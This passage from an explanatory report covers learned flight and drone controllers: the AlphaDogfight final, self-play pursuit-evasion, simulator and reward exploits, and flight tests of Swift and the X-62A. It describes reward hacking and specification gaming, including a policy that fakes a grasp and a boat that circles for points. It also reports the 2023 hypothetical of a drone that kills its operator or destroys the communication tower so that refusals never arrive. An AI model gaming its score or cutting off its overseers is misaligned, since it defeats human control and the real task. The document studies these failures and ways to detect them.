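A controller that won only 55% of such fights would still win five in a row about one time in 20. The five fights also weren't independent, because Banger could learn from each one while Falco's policy stayed frozen.

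The human pilot did learn, and by the fifth fight his hard turns got him through the early passes. He then took the fight down toward the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft counted as lost. According to Bell, Heron's agents had once broken that limit in almost half of their defensive situations, so this tactic might well have beaten an earlier version. Heron had worked to remove the fault before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit and won. The fight lasted longer than the others, which suggests that a person given 50 attempts instead of five might have found something that worked, though nobody tested this.

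The conditions also favored the computer, since Banger had to work out from a virtual-reality display much of what Falco received as exact data. But he was spared the physical strain of hard turns in a real fight. The result shows that a learned policy can beat an expert in this simulator under these rules. A test with real fighters came later, in September 2023, when the US Air Force flew its experimental X-62 against a human-piloted F-16, as MeriTalk's *USAF DARPA Hail First Ever AI Fueled Aerial Dogfight* reported.

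### Two drones and a cone of vision

The AlphaDogfight final compared finished agents, so it can't show how the choice of training opponents affected them. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied that choice while keeping the task the same. In its simulated game, two small four-rotor drones fly in an enclosed space 6 meters square and 3 meters high. The pursuer tries to keep the evader in view, which means within 3 meters and inside a cone 60 degrees wide and high. The evader tries to get out of view and stay away.

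The pursuer earns 6 minus its distance to the evader in meters, and the evader earns 6 plus that distance. Whenever the evader is out of view, the distance counts as 6. If the pursuer sees the evader 2 meters away, they earn 4 and 8, and if it loses sight of the evader, they earn 0 and 12. These rewards always total 12, so one drone can gain only at the other's expense. Separate penalties discourage speeding, jerky commands and flying too close to the walls or the other drone. Both policies set the total thrust and three rates of rotation about 60 times a second, and neither is rewarded for performing a particular maneuver.

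Tang and colleagues compared three ways to choose opponents. In *naive self-play*, the latest pursuer always meets the latest evader. In *fictitious self-play*, each learner meets frozen past opponents, all with equal probability. *Prioritized fictitious self-play* also uses past opponents but favors those the learner often fails against, while spreading a tenth of the choices evenly over all of them. If a learner fails against three opponents 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, it meets them in about 57%, 30% and 12% of its flights. The Coliseum favored opponents with high ratings, so unlike prioritized fictitious self-play, it would not give priority to a weak opponent with one awkward tactic that often makes the learner fail.

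In naive self-play, a pursuer's score against its current opponent can rise while its performance against a fixed opponent falls. In two training runs, the pursuer kept its current evader in view 16% of the time at the start, and 91% and 79% at the end. Tang and colleagues also tested pursuers from each run against that run's evader from update 10,000. The pursuers from update 10,000 kept it in view 73% and 71% of the time, but the final pursuers, after about 30,000 updates, did so only 54% and 43% of the time.

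Some of this decline is unsurprising, since the pursuers from update 10,000 had just been training against the same evader. The evaders' results are harder to explain. A simple scripted pursuer kept them in view 9.5% of the time before self-play, 4% after 2,000 updates and 12.3% at the end. By that measure the evaders finished worse than they started, so the final pursuers' high scores may be partly due to weaker opponents.

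Training against past opponents helped the evaders. The table shows how often the pursuer had the evader in view after 30,000 updates, averaged over two training runs.

| Training opponents | Learned pursuer, scripted evader | Scripted pursuer, learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 85% | 12.3% |
| Past, equal chance | 83% | 6.1% |
| Past, failures favored | 87% | 5.3% |

The differences between pursuers are small compared with the variation between runs. The evaders differ more clearly, and those that trained against past opponents were in view about half as often. But the scripted drones were easy opponents because they aimed for speeds of at most half a meter per second, while the learned ones received no speed penalty below 6 meters per second.

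When Tang and colleagues flew the learned policies against one another, those trained by naive self-play performed best on average as both pursuers and evaders, which is surprising given that method's cycling. Its evaders were the hardest for learned pursuers to keep in view but the easiest for the scripted pursuer, so a ranking based on only one kind of opponent would have been wrong for the other.

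The pursuers' average also combines results that differed by opponent. Pursuers trained by naive self-play led only against evaders trained the same way, and half of those pairings matched a pursuer with the evader it had trained against. The pursuers that had concentrated on their failures did best against the other two groups of evaders.

### Tactics that came out of the drone game

The evaders learned to get behind the pursuer. In one simulated flight, an evader dashed toward the scripted pursuer's rear, slowed briefly as the pursuer turned to face it, then circled just outside the pursuer's cone of vision. In another, a pursuer facing a rapidly spinning evader kept its distance, which let it keep the evader in view with small changes of direction and avoid overshooting.

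Nobody wrote these sequences, but the reward favored being out of an opponent's view, and the area behind the opponent is an obvious place to do that. Tang and colleagues don't claim that the tactics are new to people, and they note that the walls influenced which tactics were available.

They then put one pair from naive self-play on real drones, in a space of the same width but only 2 meters high. Cameras around the room supplied the drones' positions, and each policy ran on its own drone's computer without further training. The drones completed all ten flights, nearly 15 minutes in total, without a crash. The pursuer had the evader in view 64% of the time on average, the same as in matching simulations. But that percentage varied about three times as much between real flights as between simulated ones, so the simulator predicted the average better than it predicted any one flight. In one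 flight the evader dashed toward a wall, reversed and came around behind the pursuer, much as it had in simulation.

### Facing an unfamiliar opponent

A self-play policy trains on the strategies that its own training produces, and a real opponent may use others. *AgilePE* tested its learned evaders against three conventional guidance programs that had full information about the evader's position. The best program kept evaders trained by fictitious self-play in view 66% of the time. Learned pursuers did so 68% to 77% of the time, even though they had only the limited view they had trained with. This result is somewhat reassuring, because these evaders did no worse against the unfamiliar programs than against learned pursuers.

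Tang and colleagues trained two of these evaders. The simplest program, which flies straight toward its target, kept them in view 38% of the time on average, but the reported spread implies about 19% for one and about 57% for the other. The two had the same reward, simulator and training scheme, and differed only in the random choices made during training, so a designer who tested one would have learned little about the other.

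On this evidence, recent self-play agents can cope with some opponents they never trained against, but how well depends on the role, the opponent and the training run. The unfamiliar opponents were also a fairly mild test. The learned ones were trained in the same game with the same kind of network, and none of the guidance programs adapted to the evader's habits. A harsher test would be to freeze a policy and train a new opponent solely to beat it, or to give skilled human pilots many attempts to find a weakness.

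## Sequences that exploit errors in the simulator or the score

Training against an opponent favors tactics that exploit weaknesses in the opponent, the simulator or the scoring, because the score is the search's only measure of a good flight. A surprising sequence that scores well may be a real discovery, the result of a fault in the simulated physics, or a way to collect points without doing the task.

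A real discovery can look like an error at first. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made a move so unconventional that some players thought its operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview in which David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls this. The move helped win the game, and Go players have since adopted the idea. A Go program trains on the actual rules of Go, so a move that wins in training also wins on a real board. A flight simulator, however, only approximates the air and the aircraft, so a maneuver that succeeds there may be physically impossible.

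### Faulty physics and faulty scores

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. It distinguishes badly specified fitness measures from bugs in the simulator. Karl Sims encountered both problems in the 1990s when he evolved virtual creatures made of blocks. He first scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, hoping for creatures that walked. The simulator's physics was correct, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over.

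When Sims evolved swimmers, some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. This time the physics was wrong. His simulator used the simple Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. If a part swings like a weight on a spring, the method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔ*t*)²

where Δ*t* is the length of the step and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part swinging at 1 radian per second gains only 1% in a second, which nobody would notice. At 10 radians per second it gains 1% at every step, so after a second it has 2.7 times the energy it started with.

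In their sequel collection, Dharna and colleagues keep the same division but call the boundary fuzzy. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders picked up a wall and backed away behind it forever, because the playing area had no edge. The researchers fixed this by changing both the simulator and the score, adding walls and a penalty for leaving the area.

The stories in both collections were selected because they were surprising. They are good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of search, but not of how often they occur.

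### Feldt's runway brake

One of the stories comes from *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), which describes a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable attached to tape on two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. People often retell the story as a computer learning to land a plane, and Lehman and colleagues set it on an aircraft carrier.

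Feldt used genetic programming to evolve the computer's program. The program ran once for every 10 meters of cable, reading how much cable had run out and how fast the drum was turning. It had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, arriving at 30 to 100 meters per second, within 335 meters, while keeping the forces on the cable and the aircraft within limits and the pilot's deceleration to at most 2.8 g. Each violation added penalty points, so a perfect program would score zero. Stopping from 100 meters per second in 335 meters takes an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, or about 1.5 g, which is well within the pilot's limit. But the program did not receive the aircraft's mass as an input, and the same brake pressure slows a light aircraft much more sharply than a heavy one.

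Feldt wanted many different programs rather than one best program, because a vote among them could override individual errors if they failed on different aircraft. He varied eight features of the search, such as the functions a program could use, in 16 combinations, and ran each combination five times. Each run bred 1,000 programs for 200 generations and scored them on 25 combinations of mass and speed. He then tested the best program from each run, 80 in all, on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. On average, they passed 87% of the tests. The best of the 80 failed 392 tests and the worst failed 3,609.

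The loophole doesn't appear in that paper. Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, date it to 1997. Feldt had expected slow progress, but the search almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, as an odometer does after its highest reading. These programs were therefore scored as putting no strain on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. The story's title describes this as a floating-point overflow, but a standard floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinite, not zero, so the account probably simplifies what went wrong.

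Feldt had presumably repaired the simulator before the 1998 tests, since programs that registered no force would have failed far fewer of them. His paper warns that the evaluation environment is "a single point of failure", because it scores every program. Voting does not protect against this, since programs that evolved in the same faulty environment may all exploit the fault. Even with ordinary errors, voting gave limited help, and only 41 of the 120 possible groups of three among the ten best programs did better than their best member. The simulator also ignored the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretching of the tape, so a program could have scored well by changing the pressure faster than real brakes can follow.

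### The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

A more famous story is not based on an experiment. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that was trained to find and destroy missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone got points for destroying the threat, but the operator sometimes refused permission, so it "killed the operator." According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, he added that after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

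On June 2 the society published a correction in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The defense news site The War Zone reported that he also told the society the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, real or simulated. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

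The story is therefore no evidence that any system has behaved this way, or of how likely such behavior is. But the reasoning about the score is sound. Suppose that ten targets are worth one point each and the operator refuses three. A policy that obeys scores 7, while one that prevents the refusals from arriving scores 10. If harming the operator carries a penalty of 5, a policy that blocks refusals that way scores only 5, but one that cuts the radio link still scores 10. If each obeyed refusal earned 2 points, obeying would score 13, more than either way of blocking refusals. But a policy could then raise its score by proposing targets that the operator was likely to refuse.

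Even with the original score, a search could find the attack only if someone had programmed the simulator to include an operator the drone could hit and to stop the operator's refusals after a hit.

### Measured rates in simulated robots

Two studies from late 2026 measured how often simulator errors determine a result, though neither involved aircraft. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot in simulators made of neural networks that predict the robot's next state. In one type of simulator, at most 0.2% of episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a separate physics model, the robot fell in all 80 test episodes.

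The policies that scored higher walked worse. Three policies scored between 3.8 and 5.1 in Singh's simulators but fell every time in the physics model. A policy trained in the original developers' simulator scored 2.1 there but fell in 10% of the physics episodes. Singh's simulators had learned from 10,000 recorded steps that included no falls. Training led the three policies into states far from those in the recordings, where the simulators' errors happened to raise their scores.

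Singh's own test score also had a loophole. The policies from two badly damaged simulators ranked third and fourth of nine because they stood still and never fell. Singh then added a score for how well each policy followed the commanded speed and direction.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated robot arms placing objects in containers. The simulator sometimes calculated that an object overlapped a container's thin wall when the two weren't touching, and threw the object out. In one case a can left its basket at 22 meters per second. Of one policy's 44 failures across five tasks, 40 included such a fault.

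The researchers replayed the recorded commands but made the simulator separate the objects more slowly. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes. But 19 of the policy's successes had also included a fault, and 10 of those became failures, so the errors had both raised and lowered the score. The policy triggered these faults by accident. A search that trained in the same simulator might favor the throws that happened to help, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

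### Replays and disturbed starts

To check whether a surprising sequence is an exploit, designers can first repeat it in a second simulator that other people wrote. This should catch errors that exist in only one program, such as Feldt's overflow, and it exposed Singh's falling robots.

Designers can replay the recorded commands in a second simulator or let the policy fly again there. Replayed commands diverge from the original flight fairly soon even without an exploit, because small differences between simulators add up. When Singh fed recorded commands to the physics model, it predicted the robot's motion well for about half a second, but after two seconds its prediction was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. A policy already known to walk fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the same model, because it could adjust its movements as it went. Designers can therefore use recorded commands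 to check a short stretch of flight but need to run the policy for a longer one.

A second simulator won't reveal an omission that both simulators share, or a loophole in the score, which gives the same points in both. A disagreement between the simulators doesn't prove an exploit, since the second may be wrong. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) cites a test in which changing the method for computing contact roughly tripled the error in position and orientation.

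The next check is to change the starting position, speed or wind slightly and fly again. This catches sequences that depend on a numerical coincidence or a fixed pattern in the tests. In one case described by Lehman and colleagues, simulated creatures were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous. The best ones ignored what the objects were and ate every other one, because food and poison always alternated. Presenting the objects in random order stopped this from working.

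Tests from disturbed starts miss an exploit that works everywhere. Feldt's overflow, for example, worked for both light and heavy aircraft. These tests can also miss an exploit that works only in a small region. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm with a deliberate loophole, a bonus for holding its tip in a small area for 15 steps. A standard learning algorithm consistently found the bonus once a training target fell inside that area, but tests with targets elsewhere might show nothing unusual. A genuine maneuver can also fail this check if it needs precise timing, so a failure is a reason to look more closely.

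### Forces and information

Inspecting the forces would have exposed Feldt's overflow at once, since no aircraft can stop without a force. For an aircraft in flight, the sum *h* + *v*²/2*g* from the first section provides a similar test. Suppose an aircraft climbs from 5,000 to 5,200 meters in ten seconds while accelerating from 150 to 180 meters per second. The sum rises by about 705 meters. If the engine can raise the sum by at most 40 meters per second after drag, it accounts for only 400 meters of the increase, and the rest probably comes from a fault in the simulator.

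To find these errors, designers need a log of every physics step. The fault that threw the can lasted one step of 4 milliseconds, so a video showed the can flying but not what launched it. Software can flag suspect events, but a person still has to review them. On one task, reviewers checked 40 events flagged by Zhou and colleagues' software and judged 37 physically implausible. On two other sets of tasks, only 26% and 30% of the flagged events they checked were real faults. The software will also miss forces that are wrong but physically possible.

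The log should include the information that the policy used, because a simulator may supply data that a real aircraft would lack, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The controller had access to the network's internal memory, and it learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing. Designers can remove one input at a time, or make it as noisy as a real sensor, and check whether the policy still produces the sequence. If it doesn't, the sequence depends on that input. This may be a problem, or it may only mean that the aircraft needs a good sensor.

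Neither inspection reveals a loophole in the score. In another example from Dharna and colleagues, a policy playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race or exploiting a fault in the physics.

### Reward terms and pilots

Designers can look for loopholes in the reward by removing one term, training again and checking whether the behavior changes. *VisFly-Lab* (2026), a framework for training four-rotor drones, reports that in a racing task, the reward for passing through a gate keeps the drone from hovering near the gates without going through them.

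Removing a term from the score and retraining can take weeks, and it may take several runs to distinguish the term's effect from chance. If two terms encourage the same behavior, removing only one may change nothing. Behavior that exploits faulty physics in the simulator may persist no matter which terms are removed.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes a test that needs no retraining. The designer scores a recorded run that contains the unwanted behavior, then changes the run as little as possible to remove that behavior and scores it again. If the original run scores higher, the score probably has a loophole. This test would expose the climbing bonus that made endless climbing the best policy in the earlier example of reward shaping.

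Somebody must notice the behavior before applying that test. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tests six detectors meant to automate this step. One compares the training reward with a separate measure of the real goal, which is only possible if somebody can measure that goal. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled, the detectors found 81.7% of the exploits, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

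Finally, designers can ask pilots to review the flight, because experts notice violations of rules that nobody thought to write into the score. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for underground rock layouts that would explain recorded echoes. The layouts it found scored very well, but an expert said nobody with even slight experience of seismic data would accept them. Pilots can also say whether a tactic is familiar, as they did for the cooperative flying in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*.

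Pilots may reject a real discovery because it goes against their habits, and they can judge only what they are shown. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched video clips and judged whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth. A replay from several angles, shown with the control inputs and forces, would give pilots similar help.

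A model trained to imitate the pilots' judgments could review far more flights, but a search that used it as a score might learn to exploit it too. Research on how far a search can push such a model before its scores stop reflecting performance on the task is "largely undeveloped", according to *No Free Checker* (Li et al., 2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies.

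## What happens when learned controllers fly real aircraft

Two simulators can leave out the same effect, so an action sequence that works in both may still fail in the air. Flight tests include all the aerodynamics, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers usually fly only the policies that have already done well in simulation.

### Why a good simulated policy can fail in the air

Simulated forces are always slightly wrong. For example, a racing drone's simulated motors might accelerate it at 40 m/s², about four times gravity. If the real motors give 5% less thrust, the drone loses 2 m/s² of acceleration. After one second it is a meter from its simulated position, which is enough to hit the frame of a racing gate.

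A policy can correct many such errors as it flies, but only if its sensor readings are recent and accurate. Suppose a controller corrects a roll error at a speed proportional to the error, using readings that are τ seconds old:

rate of change of error = −k × (error τ seconds ago)

If a controller reduces an error at a rate of k times its size, but acts after a delay τ, the error dies away only if k × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. If k is 20 per second and the delay is 0.05 seconds, the product is 1 and the aircraft settles after a few swings. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the product is 2 and each swing is larger than the last. In a simulator without delay, a higher k always removes the error faster, so training there favors the abrupt corrections that a real delay makes unstable.

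Noise causes a related problem because many simulators give the policy the aircraft's exact speed, while a real aircraft has to estimate it. If a drone compares two position readings taken a hundredth of a second apart, and each is typically off by a centimeter, its speed estimate is typically off by 1.4 meters per second. Averaging more readings reduces this error but adds delay, because the estimate then relies on older readings.

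### Correcting the simulator and varying it

How much of an agent's training carries over to a real aircraft depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces that aircraft and its sensors, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* points out. One remedy is therefore to measure the aircraft. Engineers record a real flight and compare each measured acceleration with the one the simulator predicts for the same state and command. They fit a function to the differences, called residuals, and add it to the simulator:

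corrected acceleration = simulated acceleration + residual(state, command)

Then they retrain the policy. The correction is reliable only near states the aircraft has already visited. This is a problem for anyone looking for new maneuvers, because nobody has collected data in the states that a slow, steep reversal, for example, would pass through.

Domain randomization is the other main remedy. At the start of each training flight, the program randomly picks values for mass, drag, delay, sensor noise and other properties from set ranges. The policy has to do well on average across these values, so it can't depend on one exact value. First Lieutenant James Wang, a US Air Force flight test engineer, told Aerospace America that the hope is for the real aircraft to fall within the range of variations used in training.

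Randomization can make a policy too cautious. If training includes delays of up to 0.1 seconds, the controller in the roll example must keep k below about 15.7 to be stable in every flight. If the real delay is only 0.02 seconds, the controller could safely have corrected much faster. Designers can reduce this excess caution by measuring what they can and randomizing only what remains uncertain.

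### Swift against three champions

Drone racing has produced the best measurements of transfer, because a lap can be repeated many times and a crash costs little. Human racers steer small four-rotor drones through gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, Nature, 2023) described a system called Swift that raced three champions on a real track.

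Swift's policy was a small neural network that set the total thrust and three rates of rotation 100 times a second. It received an estimate of the drone's position and speed, rather than camera images, from separate software that people had designed. That software tracked the drone's motion, found the corners of the gates with another network, and combined the two to produce the estimate. The policy was rewarded mainly for progress toward the next gate, with a smaller reward for keeping that gate in the camera's view.

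The researchers trained the policy in simulation and flew it for about 50 seconds on the real track. They used recordings of that flight to build two residual models, one for the forces on the drone and one for the errors in its position estimate. They then added these models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

The track had seven gates and a 75-meter lap, and each race lasted three laps. The pilots had a week to practice.

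| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races against human champions, which shows that a policy trained almost entirely in simulation could race at their level. The total doesn't establish that Swift was better than they were, because an evenly matched racer would win at least 15 about 21% of the time. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone, and in the remaining two it was slower.

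Kaufmann and colleagues compared the paths that Swift and the pilots flew. Swift took tighter lines through sharp turns, and over the whole track it flew the shortest path at the highest average speed. The clearest difference came in the split-S, in which the drone passes through one gate, rolls upside down and pulls through a half-loop to a gate below. The pilots were faster at the beginning and end of this maneuver but slower overall. They also turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift.

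The researchers suggest that pilots plan about one gate ahead, while Swift's training took account of rewards further in the future. That would fit with how value estimates work, since they let a policy accept a slower entry for a faster exit. But this is a hypothesis, and Swift and the pilots also had different information. Swift had motion sensors on the drone and reacted sooner, while the pilots could not feel the drone move but received more video images per second.

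### Why the learned racers were faster, and a race away from home

Engineers could already fly drones fast without machine learning by using optimal control, in which a program calculates good commands from a model of the drone. For racing, the program commonly plans the fastest path around the track, and a controller then follows it. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with reinforcement learning in *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* and found that the learned policies did better.

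The researchers attribute the learned policy's advantage to its objective rather than to better optimization. If an error pushes a drone half a meter off its planned path, a path-following controller uses thrust to return to that path, even when a quicker way to the gate now exists. A policy rewarded for progress can take the quicker way. The learned policy pushed a drone to more than 12 times the acceleration of gravity and a speed of 108 kilometers per hour. Nobody had specified its path, though it still had to pass the gates in a fixed order.

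Swift had raced on a track where its developers had recorded data for the residual models. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) won a competition run by others, the A2RL Drone Championship in Abu Dhabi. Its drone beat 13 other autonomous entries and then defeated three former world champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout. According to the university's announcement, the drone reached 95.8 kilometers per hour on a winding course with a single camera. Its network sent commands directly to the motors, with no conventional feedback controller in between, so the policy had to handle the motors' real response. Because a knockout contains few races, the result is better evidence of transfer to an outside venue than of how the drone and the pilots compare.

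### The X-62A dogfights

Much less public data exists for fighter jets. Their developers call the software that replaces the pilot an "agent", a term that can include both a learned policy and the hand-written code around it.

Most of the flights have used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials, put its agents aboard in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that ACE and one of the laboratory's own programs shared 12 flights between December 1 and 16. The ACE agents fought simulated opponents at close range, and the laboratory's agents fought them at longer range.

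Four organizations supplied the ACE agents, and a safety pilot sat in the aircraft ready to take control, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the program, said the team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results.

Shield AI, one of the four, describes such a difference in *Autonomy for the World*, where an engineer on the project writes that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". Test pilots complained that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the other aircraft, and the engineers built this limit into training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately but gives no figures.

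In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The crews began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 meters) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting.

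During the dogfights, the two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to use the safety switch that disconnects the agent, according to both Kohler and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). That record covers only the dogfights, which were part of the program's 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023.

The agent controlled the aircraft's maneuvering, but people had written much of the rest of the system. Johns Hopkins APL built the software that connected each agent to the jet, and it lists simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols among its contributions. Shield AI's conditions for breaking off a fight included descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft, twice the distance in the training rules that Heron's agent had ignored in simulation. Human operators also locked onto the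 targets, a spokesman for the test wing told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This figure probably reflects the programmers' work more than the agents' learning, because training changes a network's weights rather than its lines of code. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that engineers also retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft for the next morning. The crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. The 21 flights therefore tested a changing series of agents, and a good flight by one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

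Officials have not disclosed who won, and Hefron withheld the ratio of wins to losses for "national security reasons", Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reported. On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A's front seat and decided when the AI took over. He flew with three versions of the AI in about 10 to 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’*, Kendall said, "It was roughly an even fight."

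Kendall had sounded more confident in December 2023. After a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, he said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop. He didn't specify whether he meant real or simulated fights, so the two remarks may not conflict, and neither included a score that outsiders could check.

### Intercepts in Iowa

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa used a slower aircraft, the L-29 jet trainer, and had the agent give higher-level commands. In an early project called ECHOS, human pilots flew two L-29s in simulated radar jamming. The agents only displayed headings, heights and speeds for the pilots to follow, and the pilots could ignore these cues if they felt unsafe. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that training with few intermediate rewards encouraged "emergent collaborative tactics", but gave no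 example.

In June 2024, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that an agent had directly flown an L-29 in practice intercepts, which involve maneuvering into position against another aircraft. The agent commanded heading, speed and altitude. Setting such targets protects a policy from many errors in simulated aerodynamics, but also prevents it from moving the control surfaces in unusual ways.

The opponent was virtual, and each flight included eight prepared test cases, among them head-on encounters, attacks from other angles and simulated missile defense. Lockheed Martin did not say who was in the cockpit. Tom Schnell, who leads the Iowa laboratory, said the complete system did even better in flight than in simulation, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Skunk Works Successfully Demonstrates AI in Air-To-Air Tactical Intercepts*. The company also reported "clean" transfer. Both statements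 come from participants, and neither the company nor the university released scores with the announcement.

### HAVE REMY and the simulated missile

Lockheed Martin's agents first took direct control of the X-62A in fall 2025, in a project called HAVE REMY. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with the company to train agents to evade missiles. The company revealed the tests in February 2026, and two Air Force participants, Wang and Captain Young Wu, later described them to Aerospace America.

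Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomized simulations. The best ones moved on to simulators with more detailed physics, and students watched from a simulator cockpit as they flew. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six real flights.

Two people were aboard each flight. They took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Then the crew took over and either landed or set up another test.

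The missile existed only in software, and the flights tested whether the aircraft would fly as it had in simulation. Wu, Wang and a Lockheed Martin manager all agreed that it did. They did not measure success by the number of missiles evaded, because some scenarios gave the agent no way to escape. Defense One (2026) wrote that the onboard AI detected the missile, but the aircraft was responding to a simulated warning, so the flights did not test whether an agent could find a real missile with a real sensor.

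Other details come from Lockheed Martin's own account. Its *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight, and billions of simulated missions in training. The company also used the flight results to reproduce the agents' real behavior in simulation, which let engineers test changes within hours. In Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, a company executive said the agents pulled just under 6 g while staying above minimum speeds. Such limits restrict the maneuvers an agent can fly. For example, a minimum speed could rule out the post-stall reversals that made the X-31 famous.

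### HAVE HEAT and a real sensor

Up to this point, the X-62A's agents had received data that people supplied or simulated. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the aircraft's tests still lacked real-world sensors and non-cooperative adversaries, among other things.

In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT added a real sensor to the X-62A, Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds other aircraft by their infrared radiation. This type of sensor measures direction well but, unlike radar, doesn't measure distance directly. An agent trained with exact target positions therefore faces a harder problem when it has to use the pod.

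The agent used the live data to steer the X-62A toward a real T-38 jet. It also locked onto the target on its own, which human operators had done in the earlier dogfights. Kohler, writing for the Air Force in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that AI agents used the infrared data to intercept an airborne target.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, by the company's own count. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It also doesn't describe how the T-38 target flew, and a target that holds a steady course is much easier to intercept than one that tries to escape.

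A photograph in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) shows the school's research director, Rachel Kinard, and Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing leaving for a HAVE HEAT mission on April 16. The caption doesn't identify their aircraft. The Air Force normally flies the X-62A with safety pilots who can disconnect the agent.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes other X-62A flights, made in September 2024, in which a human flew the jet while software enforced safety limits. Because a human was flying, these flights are not evidence about learned policies.

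More elaborate tests of the X-62A are due to resume in early 2027, after technicians install a new radar. In October 2026, InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported that the Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for X-62A flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, though the organizers had planned to choose only three.

### The VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, and it is unusually convenient for testing because it can imitate other aircraft. The VENOM program is converting ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them too. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that check flights began at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026 and that an agent took control in the air about a month later.

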